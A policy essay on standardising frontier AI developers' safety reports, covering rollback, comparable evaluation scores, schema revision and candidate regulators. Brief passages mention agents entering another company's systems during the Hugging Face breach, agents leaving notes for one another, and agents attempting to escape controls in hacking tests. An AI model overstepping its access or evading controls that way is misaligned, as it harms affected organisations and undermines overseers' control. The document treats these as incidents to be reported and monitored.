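Rollback works best when the developer runs every copy of the model. A review of AI companies' safety policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence includes the argument that offering a model through an API, a connection to the developer's own servers, preserves the ability to update it or roll it back. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy that the developer cannot halt. A developer that has published weights should say so in the field for deployments reached, because it could otherwise report 100% by counting only its own servers.

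Reversing a release can be technically easy but still disrupt customers who rely on the new version. If a hospital has rebuilt its booking system around a tool that only B's newest version supports, restoring the older version will break the booking system. B may then hesitate to reverse the release, or exempt its largest customers, who would keep the faulty version. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposed framework for responding to dangerous models after release, lists potential harm to the company among the disincentives to act. B could reduce the disruption by including some willing customers in its rehearsals to find out which of their products stop working.

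With agents, restoring a model does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI shut down its research model after the Hugging Face breach, but by then the agents had been inside another company's systems. Even Control Room cuts off only the model's output, and CIOL notes that the underlying research process may keep running. If an agent has started an ordinary program, someone has to find and stop that program too. Staff may also need to cancel passwords and delete notes that agents have left for one another. A rehearsal could test this by having an agent take 20 harmless actions in a test account and recording how many staff found and reversed.

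The older version may have serious flaws. Attackers may have found a jailbreak for it since its release, and it may lack later security fixes. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, so the version it restored may also have been sycophantic. Restoring old weights with a new prompt and new filters can also create an untested combination. The developer should test that combination before an emergency, and again whenever it changes a filter or learns of a new attack. The rollback fields could usefully include the date of the last such test.

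## Making reports comparable between developers

Developer B took four hours to restore its earlier chemistry filter. Suppose developer A reports that its own last rollback took 20 minutes. Before concluding that A is 12 times as fast, a reader should check whether the two entries share three things:

- **Format:** both companies fill in the same box, in the same unit, in a file that a computer can read.
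- **Definition:** both count from the order until 95% of requests in scope go to the intended version.
- **Conditions of measurement:** both rehearse in similar circumstances.

B did not warn its staff before its rehearsal, which covered 8% of live use. If A switched a few idle test servers while its engineers stood by, the difference between the two figures is weak evidence of which company is faster, even though they share a format and a definition. A common format makes figures easy to collect, and a common definition ensures that they describe the same quantity, but the figures are comparable only if the companies also measured under the same conditions.

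Some reporting schemes standardise only the format of reports. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary scheme for the G7 in which organisations report how they follow an international code of conduct for advanced AI. All use one standard structure, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, which covers 20 of the organisations, found that they varied as much in how they evaluated risk as in which risks concerned them. UDLAP, a Mexican university, says that most reports described risk management in general terms with few figures, and that the scheme's flexibility sometimes makes the answers hard to compare.

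### One virology test under two scoring rules

A 2025 example shows how much test conditions can affect a comparison, even between two models from one company. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. For its report on o3, OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models under its recommended rule, which gives credit only for identifying all the correct answers. o1 then scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, according to Reed and colleagues.

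Anyone who relied on the first pair of scores would have concluded that OpenAI's new model was no better at virology than its predecessor. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated.

A stricter scoring rule can spread scores out. As a simplified example, suppose each question lists five statements and a model must judge all five correctly. A model that is right about each statement 81% of the time, independently, gets 0.81⁵, or 35%, of the questions right. One that is right 85% of the time gets 0.85⁵, or 44%. A four-point gap per statement becomes a nine-point gap per question. The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring rule, so neither zero nor nine points should be treated as the true difference in ability.

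OpenAI had stated which format it used, and it could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. OpenAI also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole change. Both models are old, but the same problem could occur with any test. STREAM asks developers to describe their test conditions, which lets a careful reader spot a mismatch but doesn't remove it.

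### How Evaluation Cards bring scores together

Finding mismatches across the industry requires collecting scores from leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs, which use different names and formats. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) describes a public system that does much of this automatically. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. To decide what it should record, the researchers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use their results.

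The system combines three kinds of source:

- **Every Eval Ever**, a shared collection of test results, gives the scores, who reported them and any known settings.
- **Auto-BenchmarkCards** describes the benchmarks. A language model compiles each description from papers and online repositories, and the software then checks its factual consistency.
- **Public catalogues of models** supply details such as release dates and sizes.

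The system then has to match results that belong together, because one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". It looks for the exact name in a list of known aliases, tries again ignoring capitals and punctuation, and finally strips a few known suffixes. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for human review. When the researchers checked a sample of 200 names of each type by hand, the system was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. It might do worse on new data, because the researchers had refined the matching rules on the collection the sample came from.

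Each score also gets an address with five levels. The table traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH".

| Level | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A published collection that combines several benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test, with its own questions and scoring method | MATH-500 |
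| Split | A part of the test | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

If the system listed the virology test's two scoring rules as separate metrics, readers would be less likely to mistake o1's 59% and o3's 44% for results on the same scale.

Four signals then tell readers how far they can rely on a score.

| Signal | Question | How the system answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Flags a result that lacks a basic setting: the temperature (how random the model's choices are) or the maximum length of its output. Tests of agents also need the testing software, the plan and the limits on the run |
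| Completeness | Is there enough context to interpret the score? | Averages 28 fields about the benchmark, each scored from 0 to 1 |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Labels the source as the developer, an outsider or a collaboration, and lists risks associated with the benchmark |
| Comparability | Do reported scores agree? | Flags a spread of more than 5% of the scale |

The comparability rule is:

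(highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05

The system applies this rule to one organisation's results under different settings and to results from different parties. It gives no overall grade. Specialists can see which settings are missing, and other readers get a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody has documented how testers prompted the model.

### What the audit found

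Reuel and colleagues ran these checks on the whole collection. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, equivalent to three of 28 fields. This low median seems to reflect mainly how many benchmarks the Auto-BenchmarkCards system has yet to describe, rather than failings by the people who write benchmarks. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the system. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%.

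Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so readers had no second score to check it against. Where several parties had reported, scores diverged by more than the threshold in 7.2% of pairs. They diverged by that much in 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where more than one organisation had a score on the same metric. The higher figure better indicates how often two organisations get different results from nominally the same test, because the lower one probably includes many pairs for which the organisations had no metric in common.

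Organisations' reported scores for a model sometimes differ widely. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the mathematics test MATH-500. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so part of that gap may come from the two organisations testing different sizes.

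The 5% threshold is crude. It ignores chance, so some of the differences it flags, especially on short tests, may be random. It can also miss important differences near the top of the scale. Scores of 95% and 99% would count as consistent, although a model that scores 95% makes five times as many errors.

When a setting is missing from the data collected from public pages, the software can't tell whether the developer never recorded it, kept it private, or published it somewhere the collection doesn't reach. *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, treats an undisclosed detail as a claim the developer chose not to make. This gives developers a reason to publish more, but it is unfair to those whose information the software missed. The collection also over-represents English-language tests and the largest models.

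Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks and 15.1% on agent benchmarks. The low figure for safety offers limited reassurance, because outsiders can't easily repeat system-card tests that use private questions about weapons. Public pages also contain little about internal models or rollback rehearsals. A reporting law could fill many of these gaps by requiring developers to supply the settings and identifiers, which a system like Evaluation Cards could then check.

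### Company-specific tags in financial reports

Financial regulators have more experience of collecting machine-readable reports. Under rules from 2009, companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) file their accounts in eXtensible Business Reporting Language (XBRL). The company attaches a standard tag to each figure so that software can find, for example, every company's revenue. It may create its own tag only if no standard one is appropriate.

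Companies often use custom tags. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a series of staff analyses, puts their average share at 18% in 2017 and 2018, 17% in 2019, and between 19% and 21% in 2020, depending on the type of company. The share is higher in the notes that explain the accounts. For companies using international accounting standards in 2019, XBRL US (2020) gives 19% for the main statements alone and 42% with the notes included. British companies use fewer. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Structured digital reporting* (2025) found that custom tags made up about 14% of tags among the 100 largest listed companies.

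Some of these tags are unnecessary. The FRC's *Structured Digital Reporting* (2026) gives the example of a custom "Management fees" tag created when a standard tag for management fee income already existed. Software that searches for the standard tag will miss the figure. *When more is less*, a dissertation on financial reporting, found that custom tags make accounts less comparable and are associated with more missing figures in commercial databases. Custom tags may also be a sign of poor management. According to *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight*, companies with weak internal controls are more likely to create them, and companies use fewer after SEC scrutiny.

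Other custom tags carry useful information. *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion* found that analysts forecast the results of companies that used more of them more accurately. This was true of tags in the notes, but custom tags in the main statements were associated with slightly larger errors. An AI regulator could make a similar distinction by setting strict rules for the main figures and allowing more freedom in the explanations around them.

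European rules limit the loss of comparability from custom tags by requiring companies to "anchor" each one to a standard tag with a wider or narrower meaning, as XBRL International's *Enhancing comparability with anchoring* explains. For example, a company can anchor "Medium-term provisions and other related liabilities" to the wider item "non-current liabilities", so that an analyst at least knows where the figure belongs. The FRC found that companies generally met a similar UK requirement formally, but often chose anchors too broad to be useful. Some had anchored long-term assets to items for short-term ones.

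Tagged figures can also be wrong. The FRC found earnings per share of 45 pence recorded as £45, typically because the company had applied one scale to a whole table. AI reports already mix proportions with percentages, so test scores could be misrecorded in the same way. A form that accepts any number from 0 to 100 would accept 0.87 in place of 87, so it should also flag figures far from the developer's previous ones.

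In company accounts, an XBRL tag labels a figure that accounting standards already define how to calculate. AI evaluation has few such standards, so tagging a virology score doesn't standardise how developers run the test. AI regulators do have the advantage that only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an official could read every custom field by hand.

### Why sustainability ratings disagree

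Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance show that assessors can disagree when each chooses its own measurements. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. It averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

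To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases |
| Scope | 38% | One agency includes lobbying, another leaves it out |
| Weight | 6% | Two agencies include lobbying, but one gives it more importance |

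Agreeing on weights would therefore have done little to reconcile the agencies. Weights can still matter when developers have similar scores, and changing them alone reversed the order of A and B in the evaluation coverage grid. But if a regulator fixed the weights and let each developer choose its own measurements, most of the disagreement would probably remain.

Berg and colleagues also found that when an agency scored a company highly in one category, it tended to do so in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. Auditors of AI developers could have the same bias, so a regulator might ask different specialists to judge biology, hacking and incident records without seeing one another's verdicts.

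Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. But research described in *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) found more agreement about companies that applied the Global Reporting Initiative's common standard at an advanced level. Perhaps extra information gives agencies more to interpret differently when companies present it in their own terms, and a common standard helps by organising it. Companies that adopt the standard may also be easier to rate for other reasons.

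ESG ratings are only loosely comparable to AI reports, because they are outsiders' opinions about a vaguely defined quality, while most fields in a schema record facts about a developer's systems. Berg and colleagues attribute the close agreement between credit ratings partly to the clear definition of creditworthiness as the probability of default. The number of days that outside testers had access is equally well defined, but "overall safety" is vague in much the same way as ESG performance. A regulator should therefore publish the fields separately rather than combine them into one grade.

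### Rules for a common schema

No current regime combines the following rules, which are illustrative.

The regulator would issue a permanent code for each test, each version of its questions and each scoring rule. Developers would cite these codes beside their own system versions, so no one would have to guess which test a name refers to. Evaluation Cards matched more than a fifth of benchmark names wrongly. Private tests could have codes too, since issuing one doesn't require anyone to publish the questions.

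For each test that supports a safety conclusion, developers would report two results side by side, one under a reference condition and one from their own method. The reference condition fixes the questions, prompt, tools, computing time, number of attempts and scoring rule. In this example, developers A and B both report on a 200-question biology test.

| | Developer A (invented) | Developer B (invented) |
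|---|---|---|
| Reference condition | 52% | 49% |
| Developer's own condition | 61% | 74% |
| How the developer's own condition differs | More computing time | Web search, and the best of five attempts |

B's model looks much more capable in the developers' own results, but the two models' scores under the reference condition are too close to separate, because each has a margin of error of about seven points. B's 74% still matters, since an attacker could also use web search and try five times. A's 61% may be lower only because A tried less hard to bring out its model's ability, so the regulator could ask A to repeat the test with B's method.

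Developers might tune their models to the reference condition, and a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. The reference score should therefore be used only to compare models, and a low score should never count by itself as proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The same approach would work for rollback if every developer had to rehearse it unannounced at least once a year on a set share of live use.

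For questions answered with a word, the form would offer a fixed list of options. For a test's safeguards, these might be "all on", "filters off" and "filters off, with a helpful-only model". Each term needs a definition, because the FRC found that companies sometimes choose a tag based on its wording and overlook its meaning. Some had tagged goodwill under "Intangible assets other than goodwill". The list also needs an "other" option, with space for an explanation.

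Developers could add a few custom fields, perhaps five per report, for information that no standard field covers. They would link each one to the nearest standard field and explain in a sentence why that field was not enough, and an official would check the link. A custom field could add to a standard answer but not replace it. If three developers created much the same field, it would be a good candidate for a new standard field.

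### Translation tables between jurisdictions

A large developer may have to report under all three state laws and the EU's rules, which define some of the same things differently. A translation table would show how an entry made for one regime relates to the others. The UK already has a modest version of this, which lets companies use one tagged file for both the financial markets regulator and the national company register. However, the FRC found that some companies had put figures for the parent company under tags meant for the whole group.

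The following table is illustrative.

| What the developer records | Three state laws | EU regime | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Item in the transparency report | Item in the documentation form | Same |
| Computing operations used in training | Duties begin above 10^26 | Safety duties begin above 10^25 | Same quantity, different threshold |
| Theft of model weights, with nobody hurt | Not a critical safety incident | Serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | EU wider |
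| Tests for harmful manipulation | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk | Covered by the Code | EU only |

Translation works best when developers record facts in more detail than any single law needs. Suppose B logs when an agent first crossed a boundary, when a monitor raised the alarm, when staff confirmed the incident and when B filed its report. A regulator could then check B against the California, New York and EU deadlines, although they start from different moments. If B recorded only "reported on time in California", nobody could tell from that entry whether B had met New York's 72-hour deadline.

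The 64 categories that Berg and colleagues used were also a kind of translation table, and they show the limits of such tables. No indicator was identical across all six agencies, so the researchers matched indicators that concerned the same attribute. With these categories, they reproduced the agencies' ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%, but more than half of the disagreement between agencies was within the matched categories.

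Fields from two reporting regimes can cover the same subject but produce different numbers. Each row of a table that maps one regime's fields to another's should therefore show whether the second field is the same as the first, wider, narrower or only related. Software should put figures in the same column only when the fields are the same. Even then, developers would have to check their legal duties separately, because an entry that satisfies one law may omit something another requires.

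### Differences that a common form can hide

Developers might object that their systems differ in ways that uniform fields would hide. For example, one model may answer in seconds while another reasons for an hour. One company may run every copy of its model, while another has published the weights and can withdraw the model only from its own servers.

The IFRS Foundation's *Principles of Disclosure*, a paper on international accounting rules, cites the principle that comparability is not the same as uniformity. Accounting Today's *The spirit of accounting comparability defined and redefined* quotes a fuller version: "like things must look alike and different things must look different". A schema for safety reports can follow this principle by requiring the conditions to appear beside each figure, and "not comparable" where no adjustment would make the comparison fair.

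If all developers test their models under the same reference condition, whoever sets that condition decides which differences between models will show. A limit of one minute per answer, for example, would favour a fast model over a slower one that does better with an hour. The regulator could require results at both limits, so that readers see how each model's score changes with time. But every extra condition costs money, and the tests would still miss some differences. A reference test in English would not reveal that a model gives more dangerous answers in another language. Reports therefore need some space for developers to describe what the common figures miss.

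But letting each developer choose its own method can also hide real differences between models. On the virology test, o1 and o3 looked identical until SecureBio tested both under a stricter rule.

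## How often to file, how often to revise, and who should do the revising

SecureBio's stricter rule revealed a difference between the two models, but nobody can compare scores from before the change with scores from after it. Any change to a definition causes this problem, so a regulator needs separate timetables for how often developers file figures and how often it revises the definitions. Frequent filing makes the record more detailed, but if the definitions also change often, no set of comparable figures will cover enough time to show a trend.

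### Filing intervals in current law

The state laws already use several filing intervals. In the table, the first two columns describe existing law and the third is illustrative.

| When | What the state laws require | Fields that would suit this interval |
|---|---|---|
| At release | Transparency report | System version, evaluation coverage, red-teaming depth, days of outside access |
| After a substantial change | New transparency report | Record of the change and of the tests rerun |
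| Every three months | Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Incident counts and amount of use, access counts, number of changes in each risk class |
| Every year | Review of the safety framework | Rollback rehearsals, share of staged incidents detected, tests the developer plans to retire |
| Within hours or days | Notice of a critical safety incident | A short first notice, with the full record to follow |

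The right reporting interval depends mainly on when the information is produced. Test results and the number of days of outside access are known by the release date, and people need them when they decide whether to use the model. Incidents and changes accumulate while a system runs. A rollback rehearsal takes planning and may disrupt customers, so one a year is a reasonable minimum.

Quarterly incident counts can vary widely by chance. A developer with a steady rate of 12 incidents a year will average three a quarter, but individual quarters will often have anywhere from none to six. A newspaper could report that incidents had doubled when the underlying rate had not changed. The regulator could collect the figures every quarter, so that it notices a sudden cluster, but publish only the total for the latest four quarters.

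Developers should also use the same quarters. California lets a large developer choose another reasonable schedule for its internal-use summaries, so one might report every three months and another every six. In New York, current guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

A model may be used internally for less than three months before its release. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, whereas Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for about six weeks before announcing it. If B began using a model internally on 10 January and released it on 21 February, the quarter would end more than five weeks after the release. The schema therefore also needs to require reports after major changes, whatever the date.

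The quarterly report is still useful for catching small changes that add up. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer largely repeat its previous report after a quiet quarter and update only the routine figures, such as access counts, security incidents and usage. This limits the work that frequent filing requires.

### Yearly, faster or slower revision

If the regulator revises the schema too slowly, some fields stop being informative. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the older edition of the hacking test, so a schema tied to that edition would show no difference between Astra and any later model that also scored 100%.

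Formal standards bodies would probably be too slow for such fields. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, says that traditional procedures often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. At that pace, a definition proposed in December 2026 would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2029.

Each time a definition changes, a developer has to update the software that collects the figure, train the staff who check it and explain the change to its auditor. Frequent revision also shortens the period over which figures can be compared. If the regulator changed a random 20% of fields each year, about a third (0.8⁵, or 33%) would still have their original definitions after five years. At 5% a year, 77% would, and at 50%, 3% would.

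When a field's definition changes, the best way to connect the old figures to the new is for developers to report the field under both definitions for a year. A six-month revision cycle would also make this harder, because a field that changed in two consecutive revisions would need three sets of figures at once.

A yearly cycle avoids this and matches the yearly framework reviews and Illinois's yearly audits. The regulator could still designate some fields as core and keep their definitions fixed for at least five years. Good candidates are release dates, days of outside access, incidents by severity class, amount of use and rollback times, because none of them depends on a particular test. The yearly revision could then focus on the list of named tests, the reference conditions and the measures of whether models recognise tests.

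Locking in a bad definition for five years would be a serious mistake. California's emergency office took the view that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. If a schema had adopted that definition as its only core incident field in 2026, it would have missed similar events until 2031. A field should therefore become core only after a trial, perhaps two years without a major dispute about its meaning.

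### California's yearly review

California already requires a yearly review, but it covers only which companies the law applies to. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must take account of similar thresholds in federal and international rules, and of the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It must also consider how easily a company can tell, before it starts training a model, whether the law will apply. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's list of required reports gives due dates for every year to 2039 under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

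The department can only make recommendations to the Legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly report, one of several changes to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. Most Californian statutes take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change nothing before January 2028.

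There is a good argument for leaving this decision to elected lawmakers, because the definitions determine which companies face penalties, but it is much weaker for the details of measurement. Legislators have no special ability to decide whether a rollback time should start at the order or at the first alert, and a year's delay would leave everyone using a definition that the regulator already knew to be faulty. The Legislature could continue to decide who must report and on which subjects, and let a regulator define the fields. SB 53 doesn't do this. Its review doesn't cover the contents of reports or terms such as "substantially modified".

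A change in which developers are covered can make incident totals hard to compare from year to year. If a lower computing threshold raised the number of covered developers from six to nine, the total in California's yearly incident summaries could rise even though no company's systems had become less safe. Because the summaries are anonymous, readers could not subtract the newcomers' incidents. The state could publish totals for both the old group and the new one in the first year, but with only three newcomers, this might reveal which company had an incident.

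### What the OECD changed after one round

The OECD has already revised a reporting form once. The first version of its Hiroshima framework, the voluntary scheme for the G7, had 39 questions. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 24 reports submitted by organisations by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework.

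The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, which use AI systems in their work or products. Many questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how, so the answers tended to be general. Most organisations did not clearly distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do, and few gave figures such as error rates.

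A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other web pages. This makes trends hard to follow, because a company can edit a linked page after filing. A schema should require the answer itself in the field, or at least a dated copy of any document it relies on.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework in May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version has a simpler structure, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and directs model developers, application developers and deployers to the questions most relevant to their role. More than 50 organisations promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires them to complete the form at least every 12 months, and the OECD can ask for additional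 submissions in between.

Sorting the questions by role should make answers within a round easier to compare, because readers will no longer have to work out whether a company answered as a developer or a deployer. But version 2.0 may make it harder to compare the first round with the second. The OECD's announcement doesn't describe a table that maps the old questions to the new ones, or a period in which organisations answer both. If a company's answer about testing changes between 2025 and 2026, the cause could be a change in the company's practice or in the OECD's question. The group of participants has also changed, so an average across all the reports will mix improvements at existing participants with the practices of new ones.

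The OECD has not yet published its analysis of the second round, which it says will draw on reports submitted by 1 September. The new form may also repeat one weakness of the old one. The OECD's instructions for the pilot version still included yes/no questions with optional explanations, so an organisation could skip the detail that Bogen and colleagues wanted. They had recommended adding quantitative measures and stating the minimum that each answer should cover.

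The OECD has less freedom than a legal regulator to make the form stricter. Its paper on companies' experience of the first round, *The HAIP reporting framework*, warns that too much standardisation might discourage organisations from taking part. Developers can't opt out of a compulsory schema, so a regulator can insist on common definitions, although it still has to consider the cost.

### How medicine and finance keep their records usable

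Health statisticians have dealt with the same problem for decades, whenever a country adopts a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases. When the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth edition for causes of death in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics had already classified a large sample of 1996 deaths under both. For each cause, it divided the number of deaths assigned to that cause under the new edition by the number assigned under the old.

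The ratio was about 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia. Without these figures, a reader of the 1999 statistics could have concluded that in one year Alzheimer's deaths had risen by half and pneumonia had become much less deadly. Because the ratios differ so much, a single conversion factor for a whole schema would not work.

A regular revision schedule can allow for emergency changes. American hospitals use a clinical version of the classification that normally changes every October. Officials added a code for COVID-19 on 1 April 2020 rather than wait until then.

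Financial reporting offers a precedent for moving from one version of a schema to the next. The Financial Accounting Standards Board updates the standard tags for American company accounts every year, and the SEC accepts both the new version and the previous one for a time. Companies can prepare for the change, and software can identify which version a filing used. An AI schema should go further and require developers to report figures under both the old and new definitions during the transition. If each developer could choose one definition, readers would have no pair of figures from the same developer to show how the change affected the results.

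### A yearly procedure for revising the schema

The following procedure is illustrative. It produces a revision that takes effect each January.

1. **January to March: gather evidence.** The regulator lists the fields that caused disputes, the "not done" entries for which several developers gave the same reason, the custom fields that several developers created, and any serious events that the existing fields missed.
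2. **April: propose changes.** For each one, it publishes the draft entry, the reason and an estimate of the staff time involved. Developers, auditors and the public can comment.
3. **May to July: pilot.** At least two developers fill in the draft fields from last year's records, with two people at each company working separately. If their answers differ, the regulator rewrites the definition.
4. **September: publish the new version.** It includes a mapping from every old field to its replacement.
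5. **January to December: report under both definitions.** This applies only to fields that have changed.
6. **The following January: retire the old fields.** The regulator keeps the old definitions and figures on its website and never reuses the identifiers.
7. **At any time: make urgent amendments.** The regulator can add a field at 30 days' notice if a new danger appears. The field expires after a year unless the normal procedure confirms it, and an urgent amendment can't alter a core field.

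The pilot is easy to skip when time is short, but finding a bad definition takes the least work at that stage. The OECD also ran a pilot before the first version of its framework, as *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes, but companies were still unsure whether to write about particular models or the whole organisation. Having two people fill in the same field separately would probably have exposed that problem.

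The mapping should tell readers what they can do with earlier figures, as in this example.

| Old field | New field | Relation | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay before a retest, in hours | The same delay, in minutes | Same | Multiply by 60 |
| Incidents in classes 1 to 3 | Incidents in classes 0 to 3, which adds near misses | Wider | Convert with caution, using the overlap year |
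| Virology score, one correct answer | Virology score, all correct answers | Related | Keep the two series separate |
| None | Share of staged incidents detected | New | Start a new series |

Reporting under both definitions adds only one answer for each field that changed. If the schema had 60 fields and the regulator changed six, a developer would give 66 answers that year. A second incident count takes little extra work when the developer's log already contains the facts. Tests take more work because the developer has to run both the old and new versions, so the regulator could require both versions for only one model per developer.

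### When 10 incidents become 35

Suppose the regulator widens the definition of an incident to include near misses, and developer A reports these figures. Every incident that met the old definition also meets the new one.

| Year | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 14 | not collected |
| 2029 (overlap) | 10 | 35 |
| 2030 | retired | 28 |

In the overlap year, A had 35 incidents under the new rule and 10 under the old one, a factor of 3.5. The 28 incidents of 2030 therefore correspond to about eight under the old rule, which continues the downward trend. Someone who joined the two columns without knowing about the change would see 14, 10 and then 28, and conclude that A's incidents had nearly tripled in 2030.

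That estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 incidents. If each of the 35 had the same independent chance of meeting the old rule, the 95% confidence interval for the factor would run from about 2.2 to 6.8. The old-rule figure for 2030 could then be from 4 to 13, so A may not have improved on 2029. Comparing the two years directly under the new rule avoids the factor, but a fall from 35 to 28 could easily be due to chance.

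A's factor may also be wrong for other developers. In the overlap year, the invented developer B counts eight incidents under the old rule and 12 under the new one, a factor of 1.5. A runs many hacking tests in which its controls block agents' attempts to get out, so most of its 35 incidents are near misses. B's agents mostly do office work, where such attempts are rare. If B had also counted eight incidents in 2028, A's factor would convert them to 28, but B's own factor would give 12. Pooling the two companies' counts gives a factor of 2.6 (47 divided by 18), which is too low for A and too high for B.

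B's low factor might be partly due to poor monitoring. Near misses leave fewer traces than incidents that affect a customer, so a developer with poor monitoring will miss more of them. B's factor would then rise if B improved its monitoring. A's factor could also change if A fixed the weakness behind most of its near misses.

The regulator should therefore publish each developer's factor separately, with its range, and not calculate a single factor for the industry. It can also avoid needing a factor after the overlap year by keeping the severity classes separate. Anyone who wanted A's 2030 total under the old rule could then add up classes 1 to 3. The factor would be needed only for years before developers started recording near misses.

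### Which public body could run the procedure

A technical regulator needs authority to require answers, enough expertise to write good definitions, independence from the companies that report, and coverage of as many of those companies as possible. None of the existing or proposed bodies has all four.

| Body | Authority | Expertise | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act; the Code is voluntary | Receives full Model Reports | Public body | Models on the EU market |
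| New York's new office | Can make and enforce rules under the RAISE Act | New, with support from a university centre | Public body; large developers must help pay for it | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| US federal testing centre | No binding reporting rules | Already tests models, but some in industry doubt its resources | Public body | National |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Unsettled | Access to the companies' own specialists | Set up by the companies | Probably its members |

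The EU AI Office has the best evidence for deciding what to revise, because signatories send it documents that the public never sees. It also has the Model Documentation Form to build on. However, a new field in the Code would bind only signatories, which do not include Meta.

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is currently the strongest American candidate to do the revising. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services' power to make and enforce rules as broad. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 through a portal that is already open. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review. The Act can apply to companies headquartered outside the state.

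DIGIT is too new to have shown much expertise, but it will have help. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* reports that large developers will also pay a share of the cost of administering the disclosure rules. The law compels this payment, so developers can't withdraw it when they dislike a definition.

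The office's definitions could spread beyond New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer could use a New York definition in its Californian report, though California would not require it. Confidential figures are harder to share. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

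DIGIT could probably define "substantially modified" or set units for risk summaries, but its power to require something the Act never mentions, such as a timed rollback rehearsal, is much less clear.

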